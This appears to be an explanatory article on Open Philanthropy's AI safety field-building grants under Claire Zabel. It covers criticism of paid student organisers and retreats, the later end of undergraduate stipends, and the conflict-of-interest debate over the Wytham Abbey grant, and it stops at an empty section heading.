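# Criticism of Open Philanthropy's AI safety field-building under Claire Zabel, and the replies

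## What did Claire Zabel's team fund, and why?

In 2015, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. It has funded both research and field-building, which means spending to increase the number and quality of people who work on a problem, through student groups, courses, scholarships and conferences. Claire Zabel led the team responsible for much of the field-building from 2019 until early 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, several writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, criticised how the team went about it.

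Most of the money belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (Stanford PACS) reports that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Open Philanthropy to decide where its grants go. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given over $4 billion through it, and that all other donors had given a little over $100 million in 2024.

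Effective altruism (EA) and longtermism shaped the grants. EA is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and act on them. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually take this to mean reducing existential risk, the chance that something like an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Open Philanthropy separated its longtermist grants from its grants for global health and wellbeing, and Zabel's team drew on the longtermist budget.

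Zabel studied Earth systems at Stanford and worked as a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell before she joined Open Philanthropy. By her own account, she took over this area in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had run it part-time, though Coefficient Giving's staff page *Claire Zabel* gives 2018. By March 2022 the team had four members: Zabel, Asya Bergal, Bastian Stern and Eli Rose.

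### Turning money into people

*Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) is the fullest statement of the team's purpose. The team aimed to enlarge and support the pool of people "motivated and well-positioned" to make progress on AI safety or biosecurity, rather than work on those problems directly.

Zabel favored funding recruitment because, in her experience, most longtermist projects lacked people who both shared their aims and had the right abilities. If anything, there was more money than the available grantmakers could direct. Her team also had a backlog of promising ways to spend money on recruitment, which it was working through as fast as it could. In a field short of people rather than money, a grant that brings in a capable person eases the shortage, while another grant to an existing project might only add to a budget that the project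 cannot use well.

In the same post, Zabel observed that EA organisations still had many more applicants than jobs, although employers now competed hard for the most promising applicants. The field was therefore short of a particular sort of recruit, and a programme justified by that shortage would have done little to relieve it by producing large numbers of ordinary recruits. Zabel worried that her team would drift towards grants with impressive figures, such as very large numbers of people funded, at the expense of helping a few exceptional people think through the questions that decided their careers. She also feared "a glut of newer EAs" who adopted the movement's beliefs without being able to evaluate or criticise them.

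Zabel reported that her team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By 10 March 2022, when the post appeared, the team had already committed more than $65 million for that year, and she hoped to double the giving "several more times" if she could hire enough good grantmakers. The 2022 total came largely from a few unusually large grants. Some of their terms were still open, and a small part of the money was for other people to grant onward. Zabel thought "money moved" was a poor guide to results, because she judged the best tenth of the team's grants to be at least ten times as valuable per dollar as the worst tenth.

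Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page listed a total of more than 1,080 grants and $350 million in spring 2024. A year later, Open Philanthropy put the totals at more than 1,270 grants and $440 million. Zabel's four figures add up to about $168 million. If her figures are comparable with the page's, close to half of the money committed by spring 2024 dates from the three years and two months her post covers.

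### What the grants paid for

Some of the money supported existing organisations, including 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to have careers that do more good, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and conferences. Open Philanthropy lists a 2020 grant to CEA of $4,146,795 for general support and community-building grants, about a sixth of what Zabel reported for the whole area that year. Other grants were much smaller, such as $38,350 to CEA in support of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

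From about 2021, the team put more effort into running its own programmes, which individuals could apply to. It offered undergraduate scholarships, early-career funding, grants to academics for developing university courses, and an open call for outreach projects. In 2022 it added the University Group Organizer Fellowship, which paid students to run groups and covered the groups' expenses. It also funded translations of writing on AI safety and effective altruism. Zabel expected to do more with undergraduates and high-school students over the following years.

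The team also funded events. In a forum comment, Zabel wrote that it supported projects that together ran dozens of events a year, disproportionately in the San Francisco Bay Area and the United Kingdom. Her reason was that, in a survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, many reported that in-person events had strongly influenced them, particularly events where newcomers met people who already worked full-time on the subject. The events had reached these respondents, and they had stayed interested, so their answers are better evidence that events matter to people who join than that events are a cheap way to find such people. Zabel wrote in the same comment that her team asked how far, per dollar, a grant would lead more promising people to focus their careers on doing as much good as possible in the longtermist areas.

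The Century Fellowship, a two-year award for people early in their careers, offered individuals the most generous terms. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, it started at $100,000 a year, with further money for travel, personal development and new organisations. Fellows did not need a fixed project. Open Philanthropy judged mainly the candidate and expected the plans to change.

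### Time-effectiveness and cost-effectiveness

Cost-effectiveness measures how much good each dollar does. By 2022, Zabel had come to give more weight in most cases to what she called "time-effectiveness", which measures how much good each hour of work by committed longtermists does, including both grantmakers and grantees. If their time is scarcer than money, it can make sense to spend extra money to save it.

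Her example compares 80,000 Hours with the scholarships, which both try to move people into more useful careers. 80,000 Hours relies on full-time advisers, so each career it changes takes hours of skilled, committed labour. A scholarship makes the career more affordable and attractive, and needs little labour beyond choosing the recipients. Zabel accepted that schemes which spend money "directly" in this way generally achieve less per dollar, but she thought they could achieve more per hour of labour.

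She wrote that grantmakers would ideally have a trusted rate for converting hours into dollars, so they could work out a single cost. That cost is D + wH, for D dollars and H hours valued at w dollars each. In an invented example, advising takes $2,000 and 20 hours for each career changed, and a scholarship takes $20,000 and 4 hours. At $100 an hour, advising costs $4,000 per career and the scholarship $20,400. At $2,000 an hour, the scholarship is cheaper, at $28,000 against $42,000. They cost the same at $1,125 an hour.

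No one had a trusted value for w. Zabel called time-effectiveness a heuristic about which factor would tend to dominate in her team's situation, and w depends on how much money is available. When funders have more money than they can find good uses for, an hour is worth many dollars. When money runs short, w falls, and a programme that looked sensible at the old rate can look like a poor use of money even if the programme itself hasn't changed.

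The shift also led the team to spend less time evaluating grants and more time creating new things to fund. Zabel listed making this change too slowly among her mistakes, along with hiring too few people and asking grantees for too much information for too long.

### How AI safety fitted in

In early 2022, AI safety was one aim within a longtermist portfolio. Zabel's post gives no separate figure for it, so her yearly totals don't show how much went to AI safety field-building. She listed five kinds of project on which she could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more. One was AI-specific recruitment, and her examples were the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, run by the group EA Cambridge, and AI safety groups at universities. The other four were books and videos, training in careful reasoning, outreach beyond the English-speaking West, and advertising for existing material.

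AI safety funding was hard to separate from the rest, since someone recruited through a general EA group might well end up working on AI. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,889,027 over two years for the 2022 cohort of the Century Fellowship. Going by their biographies, six of the eight fellows were doing or planning work on AI risk, or recruiting others to it. One was starting an organisation called AI Safety Hub. Another had run Stanford's EA group and was now working on university programmes in AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism together.

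Zabel said she was persuaded by large parts of the most pessimistic accounts of AI, in which nearly all current plans for making it safe would fail. These accounts also frightened her. She suspected that she might underrate how likely they were to be true, because someone in her position could do less good if they were.

AI's share of the work grew after that. In August 2024 the team replaced its general call for outreach projects with two programmes. Rose and Bergal announced the AI-specific one in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. In 2026 a Coefficient Giving hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, described the team's focus as the research fields around transformative AI and the wider community concerned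 with global catastrophic risks. Support for the EA movement continues, but Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page now places it in a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds.

### Names and leaders

The capacity-building team's changes of name follow the same drift away from effective altruism as a label. Zabel called it Longtermist EA Movement-Building in her March 2022 post and Longtermist EA Community Growth in her later forum comment. In that comment she distinguished it from a new parallel programme, which she did not run, for EA community growth in global health and wellbeing. During 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its Longtermism division Global Catastrophic Risks. By October, when staff answered questions in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* on the forum, Zabel's team had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

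Zabel gave up the lead at the start of 2024. In *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that she had spent the past year looking for a chance to step back and explore other options. He said that Eli Rose would lead on an interim basis during a search for a permanent head, and that Zabel would stay on, overseeing biosecurity. Rose kept the job, and Coefficient Giving's staff page *Eli Rose* now lists him as Program Director, so the team's decisions after January 2024 were made under him.

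Zabel is still at Coefficient Giving, as Managing Director of Short Timelines Special Projects. The team looks for projects likely to matter most if transformative AI arrives soon.

### The boom and the FTX collapse

Zabel wrote her 2022 post near the peak of a funding boom. A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, had launched ten days earlier. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, Zabel's predecessor. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, said it could in principle give away $1 billion, and named AI safety and effective altruism among its interests.

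Zabel later recalled that in late 2021 existential risk reduction seemed to have a "funding overhang", meaning more money than good uses for it. Her team was looking for ways to spend more, especially on encouraging people to dedicate their careers to these risks. It was also experimenting with saying yes by default to requests that were ready to go and fitted its priorities. The money for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford intended as a conference venue, dates from those months.

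FTX failed in November 2022 after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quoted their warning that there were "many committed grants" the fund would be unable to honour. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now faced requests from projects that FTX had been supporting, and its own capital had shrunk, partly because shares in Facebook's parent company had fallen. That month it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those in Zabel's area, while it decided how much stricter to be. It still honoured existing commitments, and in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* it invited applications from those hurt by the collapse.

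The pause ended around the turn of the year. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, explained the new standard in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and asked which they would make again on a budget that could last for decades. About 40% of the money would meet the new standard, or about 70% if they included grants that qualified only under certain conditions, such as being quick to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was 55%. He added that the other 45% had not been "bad" grants, because the standard had risen, and he expected total longtermist funding to hold steady or grow. He did not break the figures down by team, so it is unclear how Zabel's grants fared, including the scholarships and other programmes that had spent money freely to save time.

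## Did paid student organisers and retreats win people over for bad reasons?

In April 2022, a month after Zabel described her team's readiness to spend money to save time, George Rosenfeld (2022) published a forum post on how the spending was affecting students, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. He thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile and wasn't confident that much should change. But he was now answering objections about flights and free weekends, some of them from committed members of student groups, more often than objections to EA's ideas.

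His second worry was about epistemics, the movement's word for how well people or groups form beliefs. Rosenfeld asked readers to imagine a first-year student who reads a free introductory book and then learns that anyone who starts a longtermist group can get pay, flights to conferences and nearly any resources the group could use. Such a student has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism, and some reason to stay when in doubt. Even an honest student could be swayed, since people are good at finding arguments for whatever suits them. Rosenfeld thought the risk was greatest in longtermism because it was the best-funded part of EA and the part where mistakes take longest to show.

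Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but got involved for the money. He had also heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip. One commenter objected that these were anecdotes and asked for a proper survey. Another pointed out that organisers of new EA groups could get the pay and travel whether or not they were longtermists, but added that longtermists could expect further grants later. The wider eligibility weakens Rosenfeld's example.

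Others disputed how the spending looked. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had been put off when he first met EA because people wouldn't pay for retreats and dinners that seemed clearly worth the cost. He saw this as a sign that they didn't take their own ideals seriously. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thought frugality had been useful as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, but that it had also kept out people with low incomes or dependants.

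Trevor Levin reported ratings from a free retreat that Harvard's EA group had just run for students. Eighteen students rated their discomfort with the spending at an average of 3.1 out of 10. One chose 9 but may have read the scale backwards. Levin noted that people who accept a free retreat are a poor sample for finding out who is put off by free retreats. The ratings are also no test of Rosenfeld's second worry, because a student whose judgement had been swayed by the money would probably be comfortable with the spending.

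### Students who argue back

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) criticised recruiting methods more than money. Its writer had known about EA for years before university, but found the local group off-putting when they arrived. Student organisers introduced people to EA by reading from prepared scripts, and logged conversations in contact-management software without asking. One organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

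The writer mainly feared that these methods select for the wrong people. An organiser can easily count new "highly engaged" members, but can't count the people who leave after one meeting, because they seldom explain why. The writer imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice has heard clever arguments for many strange ideas. She disputes an assumption in the first session and gets thanks instead of an answer. Bob feels aimless and finds the same arguments thrilling. An organiser with a target for new members will spend time on Bob, who may go on to recruit others in the same way. After a few years, the movement has many more people like Bob than like Alice.

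The writer's evidence was their own experience and that of four friends. If the theory is right, most of the damage leaves no trace, so the theory is hard to confirm or refute. The writer also made an exception for AI safety, where they thought counting committed recruits broadly made sense because one person working on the problem was worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who merely thought it important. So the argument applies most strongly to EA groups that hope to produce managers, founders and government officials, although a young research field presumably needs some Alices too.

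Zabel had voiced a fear of uncritical newcomers before either post appeared. In the comments on her March 2022 post, she said she would be delighted to support well-informed criticism. She added that a good critic would need to understand EA deeply and accept its goal of doing as much good as possible. Those conditions rule out many of the people *Bad Omens* was about. Its writer knew people with useful criticisms who wouldn't write them up even for money, because organisers had ignored them at the start and they no longer cared enough.

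### One campus in detail

In August 2023, Dave Banerjee explained in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* why he had resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group. Three months after he first got involved, he had flown to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. Nearly everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety mattered most, and he went home believing it. Some months later he decided that he had been "duped".

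Banerjee blamed two things for this sort of conversion. One was the introductory fellowship, the weekly readings and discussions that groups run for newcomers. At Columbia it began with effective charities, global health and animals, then moved to existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students convinced by the later topics tended to stay. Those who had liked the earlier ones might conclude that EA had no place for them, so each year's group leaned further towards AI.

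The other was the retreat itself. For five days, newcomers talk to confident people about subjects they know little about. Disagreeing with the organisers is awkward, and there is no time to read the counterarguments. Anyone who checks the claims afterwards has to overcome beliefs they have already formed.

Banerjee acknowledged that most of his evidence came from Columbia and from conversations with organisers at other selective American universities. He described one cohort of five students. At the end of the course, one thought climate change was the most pressing problem, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI, which he took as a sign that something had gone wrong. A commenter replied that two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science to decide that climate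 change matters most.

Both objections seem right to me as far as the count goes.

Banerjee's follow-up is stronger evidence than the count. He urged the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and he didn't follow up with the other three. Only 40% of the cohort favoured AI safety, but everyone he encouraged to continue did, regardless of how well anyone in the cohort had reasoned.

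Parts of Banerjee's account are evidence against the idea that these methods convert people. He once hosted a retreat for new members from four universities and thought he convinced none of them to take EA seriously. He also suspected that he was overestimating discussion leaders' influence, since the students who became deeply involved mostly held similar views already. If so, the groups mainly selected students who already agreed, which would still narrow the range of opinion within them.

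One former organiser at another campus described an almost identical experience and had also left. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada said none of it matched their experience, but that group ran no introductory course and paid nobody.

Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at CEA, replied that her team shared many of the concerns. The team's most common reason for declining to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments. Interviewers checked for this by putting counterarguments to applicants. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about large questions, though she wanted people to have other communities to go back to. Her team's screening applied only to CEA's own programme. Open Philanthropy ran the University Group Organizer Fellowship, the main source of pay for organisers, without CEA's involvement.

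Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs. He thought local groups made this pressure worse because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, so that EA could go back to asking how to do the most good. One commenter feared that separate groups would have even less intellectual diversity.

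### Recruiting on AI risk directly

Zabel had already made a related proposal in a memo she wrote in July 2022 for people attending a retreat and later published in *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023). She argued that recruiters who mainly worried about existential risk should talk more about that risk and less about EA or longtermism. She presented this as her own hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's position.

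Zabel reasoned that someone who believes a technology may soon kill them and their family doesn't need a philosophy of the far future to want to prevent it. She thought that if the people working on these risks forgot how they had come to the work, they would be unlikely to choose EA as the main route for everyone else, because newcomers have to accept several demanding ideas before they reach the one that matters. She wanted to keep the EA route open but try a "medium-sized reallocation" away from it for a few years.

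One of her reasons bears directly on Banerjee's complaint, although she published two months before him. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA first while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific. A group that calls itself an AI safety group doesn't appear neutral between causes, so students who join know what the organisers believe.

Zabel acknowledged that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA. In 2022 she knew of relatively few who had come to full-time work through the risk argument alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. One commenter, Jelle Donders, thought that a group built around existential risk could quickly become more dogmatic, because its members would compare causes less and understand the underlying assumptions less well. Another responded to the point about honesty by saying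 that it could also be dishonest to recruit people with arguments that the recruiters don't themselves find the most compelling. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, later made a similar case about EA organisations' wider move from longtermism to catastrophic risks, which he thought might bring in more resources but weaken the community's epistemics.

Recruiting directly for AI safety fixes the mismatch between what a group advertises and what it hopes for. It doesn't fix a retreat where everyone agrees and nobody has time to read. It may even increase the agreement, because an AI safety retreat is less likely to include anyone who would rather spend the money on malaria. Much would depend on whether the group reads its critics.

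Zabel didn't answer these comments or comment on Rosenfeld's post. No direct reply from her to Banerjee is known, and nobody in the discussion of his post wrote on behalf of Open Philanthropy. She made her fullest statement on paying students a year before his post, in August 2022, when she and Bergal took questions on the forum about the new organiser fellowship.

### What organisers earned

Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" without giving a figure. A commenter quoted the range Open Philanthropy advertised in 2023 for undergraduates in the United States, which was $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, prorated for part-time work. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, that is $22.50 to $40 an hour. A student who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would have earned about $10,000 to $18,000.

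By late 2024 the advertised rate was $21 to $27 an hour, or about $9,500 to $12,000 for the same work. The top of the range had fallen by about a third, and the bottom had hardly changed. For comparison, a commenter who had attended Haverford, a small American college, recalled that campus jobs there paid $9 to $10 an hour and that only one club paid its leaders.

Banerjee said the money hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and he doubted it had much effect on others. One organiser replied that funding had at least doubled the time they spent on their group. McCurdy recalled that pay had let her organise when she would otherwise have needed part-time work elsewhere.

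In the August 2022 thread, Zabel argued that fairly small improvements could justify higher pay. She was fairly confident that, leaving other risks aside, raising an organiser's rate from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For one organiser working 450 hours a year, the raise costs $6,750. Her claim therefore implies that a very strong group is worth at least $135,000 a year more than an average one ($6,750 divided by 0.05).

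Zabel wasn't sure that higher pay would have this effect, and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years. Her evidence was a survey by her team, in which people working on the projects the team valued most gave EA groups 6% to 7% of the credit they assigned to all EA-related influences on their path. Student groups received between two-thirds and three-quarters of that, or roughly 4% to 5% of the total. This suggests that student groups matter, but it doesn't show that paying organisers more makes the groups better.

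She also worried that generous pay would attract people who didn't share the team's aims. The results of organising are hard to measure, so a funder has to rely on organisers wanting roughly what it wants, even if in theory their motives don't matter because "we're funding work, not feelings". A commenter on Banerjee's post similarly argued that pay above the usual campus rate attracts people who want the money, and that student clubs have no performance reviews or dismissals to filter them out.

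The team's main safeguard was its choice of organisers. By August 2022 it had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly for the fellowship. Asya Bergal looked first for open-mindedness and a good understanding of the group's subject. She thought ambitious organisers who lacked these qualities could do more harm than unambitious ones, because they would misrepresent important ideas to more people. She added caring about the group's aims to her list of essential qualities after a reader noticed it was missing.

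This kind of selection may catch an applicant who is pretending, but it is less likely to catch the student in Rosenfeld's example, who has sincerely come to hold beliefs that benefit them. Zabel listed insincere applicants, better uses for the money and bad publicity as downsides of funding, but not students like this one. On publicity, she said her team preferred to explain unusual decisions rather than avoid good ones "out of fear of social censure". She also expected people to find it less strange for an AI safety group to pay its organisers well, because they associate AI with the highly paid technology industry.

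### The end of undergraduate stipends

Two years later the team gave more weight to appearances. Eli Rose, who had succeeded Zabel, announced two changes that took effect at the end of 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). CEA would take back all funding for EA student groups, which it had handled before 2022. Open Philanthropy would keep funding AI safety groups but stop offering stipends to new undergraduate organisers of any kind of group.

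Rose said the transfer made sense because CEA already mentored organisers and knew the groups better. It also fitted Good Ventures' wish to focus on fewer strategies, though he stressed that Good Ventures wasn't withdrawing from EA student groups. He wrote that neither change reflected a lower opinion of what student groups achieve.

Rose found the decision on stipends difficult. In the team's surveys, organisers reported that stipends had made them more motivated and effective and had increased the hours they worked. Some would not have organised without the money. Rose called the average effect substantive but not enormous, and gave no figures. The same surveys found that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and that some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Rose thought that students who already had to explain unconventional ideas shouldn't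 also have to defend being paid. He cited the post by Rosenfeld, who had since become his colleague at Open Philanthropy.

Banerjee had said in advance that if such a survey showed stipends were somewhat helpful, he would cut them to something like $15 an hour, and that he would abolish them only if they had little or no effect. He also wanted them to go to students who needed the money. Open Philanthropy found a real benefit and still abolished them for undergraduates, going further than Banerjee, one of its harshest critics, had proposed.

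But Rose's reasons were about how stipends looked, and he didn't argue that they had distorted anyone's beliefs. Open Philanthropy kept paying for retreats, food and other group expenses. The change therefore addressed Rosenfeld's first worry but not Banerjee's criticism of retreats.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected that choosing less cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. He argued that it also put organisers in an awkward position, since they would be teaching students to follow cost-effectiveness even when it seems strange while their funder avoided a cost-effective payment for that very reason. Habryka expected the decision to do more harm to EA's reputation in the long run than the stipends had.

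One commenter called this circular, because if Open Philanthropy believed that stipends did more harm than good once it counted their effect on other students, ending them was the cost-effective choice. Another pointed out that paid organisers may do more work than volunteers without being better value for money. An organiser's main job is to attract other students, so anything that puts them off makes the stipend less effective. Habryka answered that staff had told him that university groups beat most of Open Philanthropy's other grants by a wide margin, and that he would change his mind if someone there said this was no longer true. Neither side could settle the matter without published estimates, but the second commenter's point seems stronger because other students' reactions are part of what an organiser is paid to influence.

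Another commenter worried about students who couldn't afford to work for free. Organising a group is a common first step towards a job in EA, and without stipends that step is easier for students with family money. The commenter suggested keeping stipends for those with financial need, capped at normal campus wages, and using financial aid records to decide who qualified. McCurdy had said in 2023 that need was hard to track, and CEA had instead required organisers to ask for its own stipends.

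On 21 January 2025 Rose corrected the announcement. He had overlooked graduate students, who could still receive stipends for organising groups outside EA. He wrote that paying them was less unusual and that their time was probably worth more on average. Under the corrected terms, AI safety groups could get money for expenses, graduate organisers and full-time non-student organisers. The correction made no exception for undergraduates in financial need.

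## Was it a conflict of interest for Zabel to handle the Wytham Abbey grant?

In November 2021, Zabel's team committed money to buy a venue for retreats and conferences. The funding eventually came to £17.3 million (about $23.2 million), in two grants to the Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF) that Open Philanthropy recommended. EVF, a British charity that housed 80,000 Hours, CEA and several other EA projects, was to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Zabel was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposed grant and recommends whether to make it. She was also an unpaid trustee of EVF, so she helped govern the charity whose request she was assessing.

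The idea came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, another EVF trustee. He had attended productive workshops at specialist centres such as Oberwolfach, a mathematics institute in Germany, and thought that a similar place near Oxford would lead to more good workshops on what matters most in the world. He raised the money and asked the rest of the board to let EVF receive the money, own the house and employ the staff. According to Zabel, he and his wife also committed to covering a small part of the cost, to show that they had "skin in the game".

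Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues visited three country houses with at least 20 bedrooms, including Wytham Abbey. The other two cost about £6 million and £9 million, but he expected them to require millions of pounds of work and probably involve years of delay. Wytham was larger, and several of its common rooms could hold more than 40 people. He thought it would be somewhere between moderately cheaper and slightly more expensive than hiring venues, depending on how much it was used.

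### Why the team said yes

Neither EVF nor Open Philanthropy had announced the purchase. Forum users began asking about it in the weeks after FTX failed, when people were already suspicious of how the movement handled money. Zabel replied with a long explanation.

Zabel wrote that the request arrived while her team was experimenting with saying yes by default, especially to projects that didn't need enormous sums. The team had few grantmakers, so it also wanted to give some influence over spending to experienced outsiders who understood its long-run priorities but had somewhat different ideas about how to pursue them. Cotton-Barratt's project suited both aims.

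Besides the team's survey evidence in favour of in-person events, Zabel had practical reasons for wanting a venue. The number of events was growing fast, and good venues were often booked far in advance. Organisers sometimes found a venue's faults only after an event had begun, and a few had to move everyone partway through. Hiring a venue near one of the main EA centres often cost $30,000 to $100,000, although venues for small student events cost nearer $10,000.

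Zabel also argued that £17.3 million overstated the price, because EVF could sell the house. Her team put the real financial stakes "somewhere in the low millions". She wouldn't have been surprised by a loss, but thought EVF was unlikely to lose most of the investment. This estimate made each future event look cheaper and made the request small enough for the team's policy of saying yes by default. A mistake about the resale value would therefore have led the team to miscalculate the cost and to scrutinize the grant less.

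The team had doubts at the time and told Cotton-Barratt about them. He was driving the project but didn't want to be the main person running it. Repairs and upkeep might take far more time and money than he forecast. The team also wondered whether it was moving too quickly to find out what the property was worth, and whether anyone had worked out which events would use it. The team told him it would check how much the house was used and discuss a sale if things went badly.

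Zabel regretted that her team, while discussing how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy, had given too little thought to how it would reflect on everyone else. EVF was still called the Centre for Effective Altruism when it bought the house, so a venue for work on existential risk looked like a purchase by the EA movement. She still thought that funders should rarely reject otherwise good grants because of appearances. She didn't know whether she would make the grant again with less money available, but she thought some similar projects might still be worth funding after more careful modelling.

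### Sitting on both sides

When a forum user asked about her two roles, Zabel confirmed them. She said that large funders commonly sit on the boards of organisations they support. She had joined EVF's board partly because each role would help her do the other, including when she investigated grants to EVF. The leaders of both organisations knew about the arrangement.

A commenter named Jack was amazed that nobody had treated Zabel's role as a conflict of interest. He argued that in ordinary charity governance, a person with ties to both sides of a transaction worth more than £10 million steps aside, and that Open Philanthropy could have avoided the argument by assigning the investigation to anyone else on its staff. He also argued that it wasn't enough for an organisation to review a conflict and waive it. As an example, he imagined a charity paying his wife $300,000 for her services, and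 doubted that an auditor would be satisfied to hear that the board had considered and approved the payment.

Jack said he didn't suspect Zabel of bad faith and felt bad about singling her out. He complained that a small group of people held seats on many EA boards, often on both sides of large grants, and that leaders tended to acknowledge such conflicts and then trust everyone to behave well. He thought this made both fraud and honest misjudgement more likely, and made the movement look immature even when nobody had done anything wrong.

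Another commenter, Jason, agreed that there was a conflict but thought it was mild, because Zabel stood to gain nothing personally and he understood her to be on EVF's board more or less as Open Philanthropy's representative. He argued that her seat let Open Philanthropy judge EVF's requests with inside knowledge, not just what EVF chose to submit, and that it would lose this advantage if she had to step aside from every EVF grant. Jason also thought that a private donor could waive a conflict more freely than a charity spending the public's donations, and he presumed that other people at Open Philanthropy had to approve the grant.

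Others went further. One argued that a board seat matters only if it brings a financial, reputational or social motive, and that Zabel's reason for joining ruled these out. Another said that a funder as large as Open Philanthropy could already pressure EVF, and that a board seat at least made its influence visible.

These defences deal well with private gain, but a trustee owes a duty to the charity and an investigator works for the donor. Both want a project to run well, but their interests can differ over whether to fund it, since the donor may have better uses for the money and the charity seldom has reason to turn it down. The argument about motives also leaves out Cotton-Barratt. He and Zabel belonged to a board of six, so she was judging a colleague's proposal, whatever her reason for joining the board.

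Jason was right that Open Philanthropy would have lost some knowledge if Zabel had recused herself. For a routine grant to a familiar project, that knowledge may well matter more than an outsider's impartiality. But Wytham Abbey was neither routine nor familiar, and a second investigator could have looked into several of Zabel's own doubts for very little money compared with the price of the house.

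Jason and some other defenders agreed with Jack that somebody should have been more open. Jason thought Open Philanthropy should have disclosed the dual role and the reason for it at the start, because an explanation given only after a public argument doesn't suggest that anyone was watching for conflicts. He also wanted the donor to have known about and approved a grant of this size. In her reply, Zabel discussed the leaders of the two organisations but didn't mention Moskovitz or Tuna. The grant had no public page when she replied, and she said this was because of a backlog.

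Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (EVF) listed Zabel as a trustee in its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022*. But the note on related parties, where a charity reports dealings with people connected to it, didn't mention her job at Open Philanthropy or the £17 million for Wytham. The note disclosed £1,478,708 from the FTX Foundation, because a trustee was also that foundation's chief executive, and stated that there were no other such transactions. The auditor signed these accounts in August 2023, well after the argument on the forum. EVF's report for the year to June 2025 does name Zabel and Eli Rose as employees of Open Philanthropy with significant influence over some of its grants to EVF's projects.

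Rose's name is there because he joined the board in February 2024, shortly after he took over Zabel's team. Zabel resigned from the board on 28 March 2024, according to EVF's report for the year to June 2024. The funder's board seat therefore passed from one head of the team to the next.

### A trustee after FTX

EVF handled its conflicts of interest over FTX differently. Zabel said that her fellow trustees Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund, and Will MacAskill were staying out of all decisions related to FTX, and that EVF had commissioned an independent investigation. Jack wanted this kind of separation for Wytham, though the danger was greater with FTX because EVF faced possible claims for the return of money.

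Zabel wrote that the board was "somewhat underwater". It had planned to add trustees even before FTX failed, but the emergency delayed the search for people who would have helped handle it. The period was particularly difficult for her because many of the same events affected her main job at Open Philanthropy. In normal times, a person with two roles brings knowledge from one to the other, but a crisis affecting both organisations leaves her less time for each.

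The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into EVF in December 2022 because of FTX's collapse. EVF told the charity news site Civil Society that no FTX money had gone into the house, according to *£15m Oxford property purchase not funded by failed crypto platform, says charity* (2023). The inquiry ended in May 2024. The regulator found weaknesses in EVF's governance but concluded that the trustees had tried to correct them at the earliest opportunity and had acted diligently after the collapse. These findings concern how the trustees protected the charity from FTX's failure and don't settle whether Zabel should have investigated this grant.

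### The sale

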